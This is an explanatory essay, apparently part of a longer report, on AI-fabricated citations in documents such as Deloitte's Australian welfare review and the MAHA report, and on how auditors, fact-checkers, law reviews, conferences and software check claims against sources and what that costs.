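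DEWR's staff looked at the draft too. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues", later released in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI*. Three concerned page numbers and nine concerned broken links in 11 footnotes, so someone had evidently tested the links. None of the invented works was on the list. Their references gave a publisher or a journal but no web address, so testing links would not have exposed them. Under the timetable, the department had one more day to comment and Deloitte had one day to address the comments.

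### A title that sounded wrong

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem in Deloitte's report without using a database. The report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book whose title was outside her field. Rudge had never heard of the book and decided that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). According to Patrick, in *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*, he went to the Australian Financial Review after realising that the report used colleagues' books to support conclusions at odds with their work.

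Rudge caught this error by reading, but that required knowing one author's publications well enough to notice a book that did not belong among them. Few consultants or officials would know them that well.

After the newspaper's enquiry, DEWR looked up the report's references one by one. Its spreadsheet has about 140 entries for the final report, and staff marked about a third of them for review. Many had small faults, such as a wrong year or a misspelled name, but staff could not find about a dozen of the works. These included at least one false reference that the reporter's emails to the department had not mentioned, an article credited to Björn Regnell, a professor at Lund University in Sweden. Deloitte later deleted the reference.

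Five of the report's footnotes cite an ombudsman's investigation of welfare debts as report number 3 of 2017, when it was number 2. According to the spreadsheet, staff caught the mistake in three of them and marked the reference accurate in the other two. Five instances are too few to estimate a detection rate, but staff evidently missed a plain mismatch while looking for mismatches, as participants did with mistyped numbers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

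"Accurate" in the spreadsheet meant only that a reference matched a real source. It has no column for whether the source supports the claim.

### Whether the findings were unaffected

Deloitte claimed less in its defence as other people found more errors. On 22 August it showed DEWR a planned press statement, which said that the content of each article was accurate and that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources. The department declined to approve it. The same day, Deloitte assured the department in writing that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list.

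Five days later, the reporter pointed out that the report also quoted a judge in a well-known welfare case, Amato v Commonwealth. Deloitte attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a document that has no such paragraphs. It misspelled the judge's name and gave the case a citation that belongs to an unrelated migration case. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Rudge also noted that Amato ended in consent orders, which the two sides agree between themselves, so there was no judgment to quote.

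Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September, with a letter that DEWR has since released in *Documents released under FOI*. The letter lists a revised summary of the Amato case on page 58 among the changes, so the errors had not been limited to the references. But DEWR described the update as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes on its public page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, Tadros and Karp (2025) found that Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list.

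Deloitte maintained that none of this affected its findings or recommendations, and a DEWR spokesman agreed that the report's substance remained. The recommendations did stay the same. Much of the report rests on computer code, interviews and internal documents, which a false reference to a law book does not necessarily affect. But the footnotes to the interviews give only record numbers for material "held on file", so outside readers have to trust the firm for that evidence.

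The replacement references are a better test of the defence. If AI had only garbled a real citation, Deloitte could have restored the original. This may have happened with the invented book about Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, attributed to Rudge's colleague. Deloitte replaced it with a chapter she had co-written in a real book from the same publisher and year, and a formatting tool could have confused the two. But the report had cited the invented book six times, with page numbers, and the replacement citations gave none.

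The explanation fits another replacement less well. The report had cited an invented article by Carolyn Adams about welfare and the regulation of behaviour. Deloitte replaced it with her article on the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office, from a different journal and year, and a second article by two other authors. Reformatting is unlikely to have turned a citation of either one into a citation of an article about welfare. If the original claim had come from one source, Deloitte should not have needed two new ones.

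Rudge made a similar argument about the corrected report. In Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, he says that Deloitte replaced a false reference with five to eight others, which suggests that the original claim did not rest on any particular evidence. Authors sometimes add references to a familiar point for reassurance, so a longer list is not proof of this. But Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* that two academics also questioned whether their work was relevant to the claims the corrected version cited it for.

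The report also cited a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support its recommendation to build the system from separate modules. The reporter said in an enquiry that Carney argues in the article against overly rigid rules about what people must do to receive benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and argued that modules would make the system more flexible. It corrected the title, but the correction could not settle whether the article supports the recommendation.

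Deloitte's claim is therefore plausible for its findings about the computer system and weaker for passages that relied on legal and regulatory scholarship. A second review can also miss errors, even when everyone knows there is a problem. The corrected version had been through what Deloitte called a comprehensive independent review, under its chief risk officer, yet Karp found new citation errors in it. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026.

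### How much Deloitte repaid

The correspondence shows that the refund was A$97,587.11 including tax, though news reports give different figures. In a letter dated 8 September, DEWR asked Deloitte to repay that amount, the final instalment of its fee. A department spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000. The Department of Finance told a Senate hearing that the figure was A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

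Some accounts round the repayment to A$98,000. The US$290,000 in Paoli's headline is the value of the whole contract, about A$440,000. Deloitte repaid 22% of that.

### Two American health documents

The MAHA report came from a commission of senior officials led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A week after its release in May 2025, the news outlet NOTUS reported that at least seven of the studies it cited did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as first author of one of them, told NOTUS she had not written it. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government issued a corrected version, saying the substance was unchanged.

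Formatting cannot explain all the errors. The report cited a real review for a claim about psychotherapy, but one of the review's authors told NOTUS that it had not covered the subject. Checking only that the review existed would not have caught this error.

In June 2026 Kennedy's department, Health and Human Services (HHS), issued new rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Every programme would have to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the grant notices supported this requirement with seven citations. Two counties and two organisations sued, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, checked all seven citations and described the results in a sworn declaration.

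Two of the cited articles did not exist. Three other citations named real authors and had titles close to those of real articles, but gave the wrong journals. The plaintiffs found the articles that HHS may have meant, but those did not support the claims. HHS had cited one for a point about adolescents' sexual decisions, but it concerned infection rates among adults with several partners. Correcting only the journal names would have left that error in place. Nobody challenged the other two citations, but they could still be wrong.

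In August, Judge Christopher Cooper ruled against HHS and halted changes that would have cut tens of millions of dollars from local grants, according to *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026). The false citations take up one passage of his 61-page opinion. He also relied on the law behind the programme, which reserves three quarters of the money for methods that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. HHS itself had written that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, so it would have struggled to meet that requirement even with accurate citations.

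Crosscheck points out that the false citations appeared where the law required evidence and little existed. It suggests that HHS produced a body of research because it needed one. The errors could also have arisen without intent to deceive, if someone asked a language model for studies on a subject with little literature, as one of Visani Scozzi's researchers did.

One case isn't enough to show that false references usually collect around poorly supported claims, but if they do, a reviewer with little time should start with those claims. Suppose a document has 60 references, and five of the seven on its newest proposal are false while the other 53 are sound. A reviewer who looks up seven references at random has a 47% chance of finding at least one false one, while a reviewer who looks up the seven on the newest proposal finds all five.

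### Consultants, a draft policy and a reading list

Deloitte's plan for Newfoundland and Labrador cited a paper and listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing at Dalhousie University, among its authors. She told the Independent, a local news outlet, that the paper does not exist (Fortune, 2025). She had worked with only three of the six other listed authors. The reference could have looked right even to someone who knew that some of these people did research together.

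Deloitte's Canadian firm told Fortune that it stood by its recommendations and was correcting a small number of citations. It said it had used AI only to support some of the research citations, not to write the report. Deloitte's Australian firm gave a similar explanation, in which AI also came into the report through the references. A rule that staff must review AI-written text could miss this use, because staff may not think of a reference list as AI-written.

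In 2025, KPMG published a report on the benefits of AI. An investigation found it full of AI errors, according to *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026). GPTZero counted only five accurate citations out of 45, though some of the other 40 may be real sources cited with wrong details. GPTZero also warned that such errors are becoming more common, according to *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026). As with its NeurIPS list, GPTZero had a commercial interest in the result, but anyone with the report can look up the citations.

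Unlike the others, South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy, in April 2026, after News24 reported that it contained fictitious references. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists the policy among five such embarrassments for governments. Because the policy was still a draft, outsiders found the errors before it could take effect. Withdrawing the whole policy gives officials a chance to ask what each claim was based on, though it may seem excessive for six references, whereas replacing the references one at a time can leave an unsupported claim in place with a real source cited for it.

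When several parties handle a document, each can leave the checking to another. In May 2025, for example, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 books did not exist, though most were attributed to well-known novelists. A freelancer had compiled the list with AI and had not checked it. A syndicate sold the supplement containing the list to the newspaper, whose newsroom did not review it. Readers soon found the errors, which any of the three could have caught by searching for the titles in a bookshop's catalogue.

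Lawyers, by contrast, sign their court filings and answer to a judge for their contents. Even so, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, submitted a filing with AI errors in April 2026.

### Why outsiders find the errors

The people who exposed these documents often knew a supposed author or were one. Rudge worked at the same university as the professor. KPMG's report on research integrity cited a book chapter and credited it to four people. Two of them, Adam Marcus and Ivan Oransky, founded Retraction Watch, which exposed the false reference. The book is real, but none of the four contributed to it. In the MAHA and Newfoundland cases, reporters got confirmation from researchers named on the invented papers.

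This kind of discovery depends on luck, because the false reference must name a real person and the document must reach someone who knows that person's work. Fabricated references tend to name prolific authors, which should improve the odds, but it took detection software to find the 100 in NeurIPS papers.

Other people who found errors, most clearly Talmor, had no special knowledge and just tried to locate the sources. She also had a reason to hope that the references were false, which reviewers inside an organisation usually lack. Finding such an error can win a case for a lawyer, and it gives a reporter a story and GPTZero publicity for its product, but it gives an official with three days left to finish a report more work and a delay.

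Errors that insiders catch before publication rarely leave a public record. Deloitte's staff corrected some errors in the AI output, but the public knows this only because the firm had to defend itself for missing others. The seven cases here therefore can't show how often review fails, because we don't know how many similar documents passed review or how many of those contain errors that nobody has looked for.

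The cases also overrepresent fabricated references. A reporter can prove in one sentence that a book does not exist, and readers need no expertise to see why that matters. Showing that a real article does not support a recommendation takes longer, and the organisation can dispute the finding, as Deloitte did over Carney's article. Wiki Education found unsupported claims far more often than invented references in the AI-written articles it checked, so the documents in these cases may contain many more errors than the press reported.

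### Where AI use is admitted and where it is inferred

Both Deloitte firms have acknowledged that AI was involved in their false references. In the other cases the evidence is less direct. Washington Post reporters found that some web addresses in the MAHA report's footnotes contained a marker that ChatGPT attaches to its citations. This is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find sources, but it does not show who did so or how much of the report came from it.

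Judge Cooper inferred AI use from the errors, calling nonexistent and unsupportive studies "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), presents AI use as fact. The inference is reasonable for a 2026 document with two invented articles among seven citations. It would be weaker for a single wrong journal name, because the audits of medical papers found that authors made many citation errors before language models existed.

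Disclosing AI use can still mislead readers about where the errors came from. In its corrected Australian report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system, which DEWR had approved for analysing computer code. Rudge took this as a confession that AI had done the core analysis, and told Tadros and Karp that the recommendations could no longer be trusted. But in its September letter, Deloitte had blamed the false references on ChatGPT and MyAssist, which staff had used separately to format citations. Deloitte did not mention that use in the list of changes it sent with the corrected report. AI did assist with part of the analysis, but nothing in the letters suggests that it caused errors there.

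Deloitte was also slow to tell its client that AI had caused the errors. On 2 September it told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause. DEWR replied that Deloitte had never told it AI was responsible, and asked the firm to correct the statement in writing. In October an unnamed source told Tadros and Karp that Deloitte's internal review had linked the problems to human error and had reached no conclusion about AI, although Deloitte had by then confirmed in writing that AI tools had produced the false citations. Anyone who relied on the press accounts alone would have had the cause wrong until the letters were released.

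## How institutions check claims against sources, and what it costs

DEWR's staff looked up Deloitte's references only after a newspaper asked about them, and their spreadsheet had no column for whether a source supported the claim it was cited for. Some organisations open the sources before they publish. Government auditors, magazines, law reviews and medical researchers had routines for this long before language models, but they differ in who does the checking and what records they keep.

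### Auditors and magazines

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress and checks every line of its reports in two steps (GAO, 2019). In the first step, called indexing, the team that writes a report links each sentence to the evidence behind it, such as a document or an interview. Staff once did this on paper and now do it electronically. In the second step, called referencing, an analyst who did not work on the report opens each link and gives the sentence a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The analyst must judge whether the evidence is credible and sufficient, as well as whether it matches the sentence.

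The index links claims to their sources, so someone else can repeat the check later. GAO reviews its own quality control every year, and every three years a team of international auditors examines the records to see how well the indexers and referencers did their jobs. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) also require audit organisations that follow them to run a quality-management system and to finish evaluating it by 15 December 2026. Such reviews can establish that staff followed the procedure, but they don't measure what share of wrong sentences a referencer catches, and GAO does not appear to have published that figure.

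Magazine fact-checkers use a similar routine. In the version taught in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fact-checking 101*, the writer gives the checker an annotated, nearly finished story and the backup material. The checker reads the story, marks every fact, and contacts the people quoted or described early, because they take time to reply. While waiting, the checker works through the easier facts and ticks off each one when it is confirmed. The list of things to check includes "things you think you know are true", which is sensible because many people miss the error when a question puts Moses, rather than Noah, on the Ark. At the end, the checker has a marked-up copy of the story and a file of backup material. In Nieman Storyboard (2025), a former checker recalls doing this with a highlighter on double-spaced printouts.

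Checkers can support a claim with a document or with a person who confirms it. Checkers at The Atlantic (2024) verify broad generalisations as well as details and quotations. Checking a very short article takes a few hours, and checking a complex one with legal risks can take months.

No published study seems to have measured how many errors magazine checkers catch. Wineburg and McGrew found that fact-checkers were quick to identify who was behind a website, but checking a manuscript is a different task. In 2018 the German magazine Der Spiegel admitted that its reporter Claas Relotius had invented people and scenes in articles that its large fact-checking department had passed. A checker who depends on the writer's own notes can confirm only that the article matches the notes.

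Few newsrooms work this way now. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), The Nation has interns check facts, while in most newsrooms reporters alone check their own stories and the legal department makes the final decision.

### Law reviews and medical reviews

Students edit most American law reviews, and they check the footnotes before an article goes to press. They collect a copy of every cited source, open it at the cited page and compare it with the sentence in the article. Quotations have to match word for word. Editors usually keep the copies with the relevant passages marked, so a senior editor can repeat the check.

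The Bluebook, the citation manual that most of these journals follow, has terms for how a source supports a claim. A footnote that gives only the source means the source states the claim directly. "See" means the source clearly supports the claim without stating it, "cf." means it supports the claim by analogy, and "but see" means it supports a contrary claim. The student therefore has to decide how far a source supports a claim, and the judges in several audits of AI text disagreed on that question. An editor following this procedure would have discovered Deloitte's invented quotation from the Amato case when looking for the cited paragraphs. No one appears to have tested student editors with planted errors, so how often they miss errors is unknown.

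Double data extraction has better evidence behind it. A systematic review combines all the studies on a medical question, using figures from each, such as how many patients recovered. Two people read each study separately and fill in copies of the same form. They then compare the forms and settle any differences by discussion or by asking a third person. The two forms and the agreed version are the record, and a figure is supported if it matches the study under rules the team wrote beforehand. Cochrane requires this method for outcome data in its reviews.

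In 2006, Buscemi and colleagues compared double extraction, in which two people extract the data independently, with a method in which one person extracts the data and a second checks them against the study. The second method took about 36% less time but produced about 22% more errors. For most outcomes, the review's estimate of how well the treatment worked was similar with both methods.

GAO's referencers, magazine checkers and law-review editors all see the claim before they open the source, so they may find in the source what the claim has led them to expect. A checker could instead read the passage first, write down what it says and only then look at the claim. That would take longer, and it is unclear whether it would improve the checking of ordinary reports.

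### A claim table

An organisation without GAO's resources can keep the same record in a table, with the author filling in the first three columns and someone else the last two. The example below checks a made-up draft about how science is coping with AI-written papers. The draft cites three real sources and an invented article by Marsh and Patel. The announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains a new limit on submissions to arXiv, and another from ICLR (2026) looks back on the conference's latest round of reviewing. The third real source is The Atlantic's account of its checking. A desk rejection is one that the organisers make without completing the usual review.

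| Claim in the draft | Source | Exact passage | Checker's verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. | Boboris | "This September, arXiv received 40,363 submissions" | Supported | Keep |
| ICLR accepted 37.4% of the valid submissions it received. | ICLR | "representing an acceptance rate of 27.4%" | Wrong figure | Change to 27.4% |
| ICLR rejected 779 papers for fabricated references. | ICLR | "779 submissions were desk rejected for procedural/content violations" | Unsupported claim: the total covers every kind of violation | Rewrite, and leave out any number for fabricated references |
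| Limits on submissions make reference lists more accurate. | Marsh and Patel (2025), *Journal of Preprint Policy* | None | Fabricated reference | Delete the claim unless the author finds real evidence |
| The Atlantic takes months to check an article. | The Atlantic | "a few hours" for short pieces, "weeks or even months" for complex ones | Partly supported | Change to "from a few hours to months" |

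Source lookup catches only the error in the fourth row, because the other references are correct. A checker needs the source passage to find the wrong figure in the second row, and has to read all of it to find the error in the third. Someone who searched ICLR's page for "779" would find the number in a sentence about rejected submissions and could easily approve the claim.

The action column helps prevent a checker from replacing an invented article with a real one that doesn't support the claim, as Deloitte seems to have done. The checker should enter a replacement source as a new row and open it too.

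### What the checking costs

The MAHA report had 522 footnotes. If a checker needs five minutes to find each source, locate the passage and compare it with the claim, the whole list takes

522 × 5 minutes = 2,610 minutes = 43.5 hours

This is just over a week's work for one person, or a long day for five people. The estimate assumes that each check takes five minutes, but a web page with a direct link may take one minute, and a long report cited without a page number may take half an hour.

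Much of that time probably goes on finding the passage. In the CSIRO experiment, members of the public with the article already open took about 46 seconds to judge an answer correctly, and at that rate 522 checks would take under seven hours. A good reason to build the table while writing is that an author who has just read the passage can copy it in seconds, while a checker given only a reference has to search for it. GAO's sentence-by-sentence standard takes longer, since a referencer spending five minutes on each sentence would need 83 hours for a 1,000-sentence report.

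Checking Deloitte's Australian report against its sources would have cost little compared with the report's price. DEWR's spreadsheet has about 140 entries, so at an assumed five minutes each, the work would have taken less than 12 hours. Even at an assumed A$200 an hour, it would have cost about A$2,300. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the refund was A$97,587. Two people could have finished the check in the one day that the timetable gave DEWR for its final comments.

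Checking AI output can take more time than the AI saves. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but requires fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced member of staff. Hopkins thinks using the tool may still be sensible as long as the organisation counts the checking time and knows who is doing the work.

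An organisation that can't check everything can check the most consequential claims in full and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 60 of the 522 footnotes support recommendations. Checking those takes 5 hours, and checking 100 of the other 462 takes another 8 hours 20 minutes. The total is less than a third of the time needed to check all 522. If five of the 462 references were bad, the sample would have a 71% chance of including at least one of them.

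Professional fact-checkers can't check every false claim in circulation, so they have to choose which ones to check. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) sets out a model that ranks claims by the harm they could do, either immediately or cumulatively. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying it since 2024. By similar reasoning, reviewers of a report would first check dosages, legal quotations and figures used in spending decisions. The HHS grant notices are a reason to also prioritize any claim that a law or funding rule requires the author to support.

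A reviewer who ranks claims by consequence has to judge them from the draft, and may pass over a sentence that looks like background but supports a later conclusion. The random sample gives such sentences some chance of being checked.

### Automated reference checkers

Software can take over much of the source lookup. A checker first splits the reference list into entries and picks out each title, author list, year and identifier. It then looks for a matching record in one or more databases. İlter's audit of 50 survey papers used a method that is typical in outline:

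1. If the reference has a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles, the program looks it up and compares the registered title with the cited one.
2. If it has an arXiv number, the program does the same with arXiv's records.
3. If neither confirms the reference, the program searches for it in two large databases, Crossref and OpenAlex.

The program scores the similarity of two titles by how many letters differ. It accepts a reference at 85% or above and labels anything from 50% to 85% a partial match. Below 50%, it reports the work as "not found", but only if every search went through. If a database failed to respond, it reports "not checked". İlter argues that a tool without a "not checked" category will flag real works as invented when they are missing from the databases.

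The program confirmed 8,645 of 9,281 references without help and left 326 for a person to judge. At five minutes each, those 326 would take 27 hours, while looking up the whole set by hand would take 773 hours. İlter spent less time than that because the records already found settled 280 of the 326, and only 46 needed a search of publishers' pages and the web.

Thirteen of the 326 references were fabricated. The program marked only five of them as not found or as carrying another work's identifier. It classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers. An editor who followed up only the references that the program couldn't find would have missed most of the fabrications.

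Other tools differ mainly in where they search. According to Badalova and Mayr, HalluCiteChecker uses stored copies of three databases, which cover mainly computing and related fields, while Hallucinator queries about ten services, including PubMed for medicine. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a tool that queries three databases and returns results within seconds, so authors can check references as they write.

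Automated checking is attractive mainly because it is fast and cheap. Russinovich and colleagues ran RefChecker over one conference's papers for about four cents a paper. At that price, software could check a month's submissions to arXiv for around $1,600, not including the cost of having people review what it flags.

Developers' accuracy figures may not show how often a tool's flags are wrong. In *Hallucination Detector* (2026), the developers report that their tool flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fabrications from NeurIPS papers. But the test set contained no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. The developers acknowledge this and say the most important next step is to test the tool on a mixture of real and false references. GPTZero told Goldman that its tool is more than 99% accurate, but few references in ordinary papers are false, so most of the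 tool's flags could still be wrong.

A person has to decide whether a flag indicates an error. Badalova and Mayr recommend comparing the identifier, title, authors and venue by hand. Some mismatches have innocent causes that only a person is likely to recognise. İlter found two references with identifiers that a publisher displays as DOIs but never registered, so they could not work. ICLR's tool flagged papers with non-English titles that authors had translated into English.

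These tools stop at the second of the four questions, whether the source is the work described. A language model can attempt the third, whether the source supports the claim, as the auditing agent in *ScientistCrew* did. But its verdict shouldn't replace the source passage for human reviewers, because people in the CSIRO experiment caught few errors when they had only an AI's explanation.

### Rules that add a check

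Several conferences have made reference checking a separate stage of review. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR at first relied on area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, to notice fabricated references. It also announced that it would use detectors of AI-written text to direct them to suspicious papers, but would act only if a person found concrete evidence. ICLR later described a more systematic check, in which software extracted the references from submissions and searched for them in several databases and on the web. Area chairs examined the flags, and the program chairs, who run the conference, then checked all of them again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and offered an appeal.

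ICLR calls the tool's rate of false alarms significant but doesn't give a number, and it doesn't say how many papers it rejected for fabricated references. It desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%), a higher rate than in earlier years, and attributes the increase partly to the reference check. Outsiders can't calculate from this how well the check worked.

The language-technology conference ACL reported that reviewers for its 2026 meeting found many references to works that did not exist. The organisers rejected those submissions, then ran software on the final versions of the accepted papers and had senior committee members confirm each problem it flagged. Over 100 accepted papers still cited nonexistent work. ACL initially rejected them all, but later decided that they must go through the normal resubmission process.

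This is some of the best available evidence on peer review and fabricated references, because it covers both catches and misses. It shows that some reviewers find such references when a conference has a clear rule against them. But ACL did not say how many submissions it rejected at the first stage, so the reviewers' detection rate is unknown. If they stopped 100 papers, they caught about half of those known to be affected, and if they stopped 900, they caught about 90%.

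EMNLP, another language-technology conference, used GPTZero's software to check every reference in every submission in 2026. According to GPTZero, senior committee members verify the flagged entries. A paper with a reference they can't verify may be rejected, and its authors may be unable to submit to EMNLP in 2026 or 2027. A reference they can't verify could still be real, such as one to an obscure thesis. Because the penalty is so heavy, the committee has to search much more thoroughly than the software does.

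A smaller conference may need such a check just as much. Denny and colleagues found fabricated references in 2.3% of the papers at the main computing-education conference in 2026. They argue that authors, reviewers, organisers, editors and publishers share responsibility for the problem. The Chicago Sun-Times' reading list also got through because responsibility was shared, so a conference that accepts this argument still needs to name a person to open the sources.

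### Rules that assign blame or limit volume

Other rules assign fault for an error but leave someone else to find it. In May 2026 arXiv clarified its penalty for unchecked AI text. According to 404 Media, authors face a one-year ban, with further conditions on later submissions, if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Such evidence includes fabricated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv's scientific director described the same high threshold.

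The threshold protects authors from accusations based on writing style, but an author who copied a false reference from another paper could be banned without having used AI.

Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). At about 45 references per paper, September's submissions contained roughly 1.8 million references. Looking them up by hand at five minutes each would take about 150,000 hours. The ban may still lead authors to check their own references, but the largest audit of arXiv stops in 2025, before the clarification, so it can't show whether they do.

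In October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation tools. Submissions had doubled in two years, and September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns, as the science blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

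Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but because October is a day longer, the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month can't show whether the limit slowed the growth, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The limit also doesn't check any references, though at best it leaves moderators more time to do so.

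STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to find out whether authors understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important problems their authors don't understand. Submissions to the 2027 conference are public and carry the authors' names, and each author may appear on at most five. Authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them explains the work, and disclose any substantial use of AI.

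STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the videos, but allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A talk could show that an author can't explain a proof, but it is unlikely to reveal a false reference or a misquoted theorem, because an author who understands the result well may still have let a model fill in the bibliography.

The organisers call these policies experiments. The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665. Watching each video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Authors will hear the decisions in February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the videos help.

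Courts rely mostly on holding lawyers responsible for what they file. Some American judges require lawyers to disclose AI use or to certify that a person has checked any AI-written text, but a certificate adds a check only if the lawyer opens the cases before signing. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were invented, and said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. Such penalties have not ended the problem, as Sullivan & Cromwell's filing in April 2026 showed.

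Courts have a second safeguard in the opposing lawyer, who has a reason to check. Hopkins describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and apparent signature of a real transcriber. Rereading the transcripts would not have revealed the problem, but the opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber, who had not produced or certified the documents.

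Disclosure clauses in government contracts are another way of assigning responsibility. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that let an agency require suppliers to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure helps if the buyer responds by checking more. It is less useful if the supplier's staff don't think of the tool as part of the work, and Deloitte's team classed the AI formatting of citations as a publishing task. A contract could also require a claim table with the report and make payment depend on the buyer's own check of a sample. No evaluation has measured how many errors such clauses prevent.

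### Delay, blocked sources and box-ticking

Checking takes time at the end of a project, when the least time is left. Part of the delay is avoidable, because authors can record the supporting passages from their sources as they write, and a checker can start on finished chapters before the rest are done. An organisation that won't accept the remaining delay should at least shorten the document, because a report with 100 references that someone has opened is more useful than one with 500 unopened references.

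Some sources are behind paywalls, out of print or confidential. An author needs access to a published work to cite it, so the checker can ask for a copy of the cited page. An author who can't supply one may never have read the page. Interviews and internal records are harder to check. GAO's referencer can open them because the referencer and the author both work for GAO, but outside readers have to trust GAO, as readers of Deloitte's report had to trust the notes Deloitte held on file. When a checker can't open a source, İlter's "not checked" is a better entry than a tick, and the published report can say that the source wasn't checked.

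A more serious worry is that a tired checker can tick 500 rows of the table without thinking, and the completed table then makes the document look safer than it is. The junior reviewers in the COBPeer study did better with a form that required an answer to every question, but they were volunteers working on a single manuscript. Asking the checker to copy out the words that support each claim makes it harder to tick rows without thinking, though an author or checker could have a model do the copying.

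A manager could test a checker directly by adding ten false rows to a table of 200, counting how many the checker finds, and removing the rest before publication. Hopkins similarly asks for evidence that reviewers can catch realistic failures under their working conditions. The planted rows need to include unsupported claims and real numbers with the wrong meaning, because a test of only obvious fabrications would overstate the checker's ability.

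Hopkins also wants approval to apply to a specific version of a document. In the Florida case *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a lawyer told an appeal court that he had found the fabricated authorities in an AI draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft reached the court anyway. Topaz's chatbot added a false reference to a text whose citations he says he had already checked. Organisations can guard against this by locking the text after the check or sending every later change back to the checker.

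### Errors that can survive a full claim table

A table can be correct in every row and still support a misleading report. Suppose ten trials have tested a drug, and two found a benefit while eight found none. A draft that cites only the two successful trials, and describes both accurately, passes every check in the table. The other eight trials have no rows, so a checker who works down the table won't see that they were left out.

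Omissions within a source are easier to find, but only if the checker reads beyond the quoted passage. In the imaginary blood-pressure trial, a row could quote the fall of 4 points exactly but leave out the source's next paragraph, which reports that 30 of the 200 men dropped out with dizziness. A short quotation is quicker to check, but the checker is more likely to miss this kind of omission.

Unreliable sources can also pass this kind of check. A claim may match an article from the American College of Pediatricians word for word, and the claim table will list it as supported, even though the college is a small breakaway group. GAO's referencers have to judge whether evidence is credible, and the Association of Health Care Journalists has checkers assess the backup material and look at the story as a whole. A claim table needs a separate column for the source's reliability, and a checker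 who looks outside the document to find out who produced the source.

To catch selective use of evidence, someone has to search for what the draft leaves out. An institution could give the report's main conclusions, without the references, to a specialist who did not write it and ask for the strongest evidence against them. This is slower and more expensive than checking rows.
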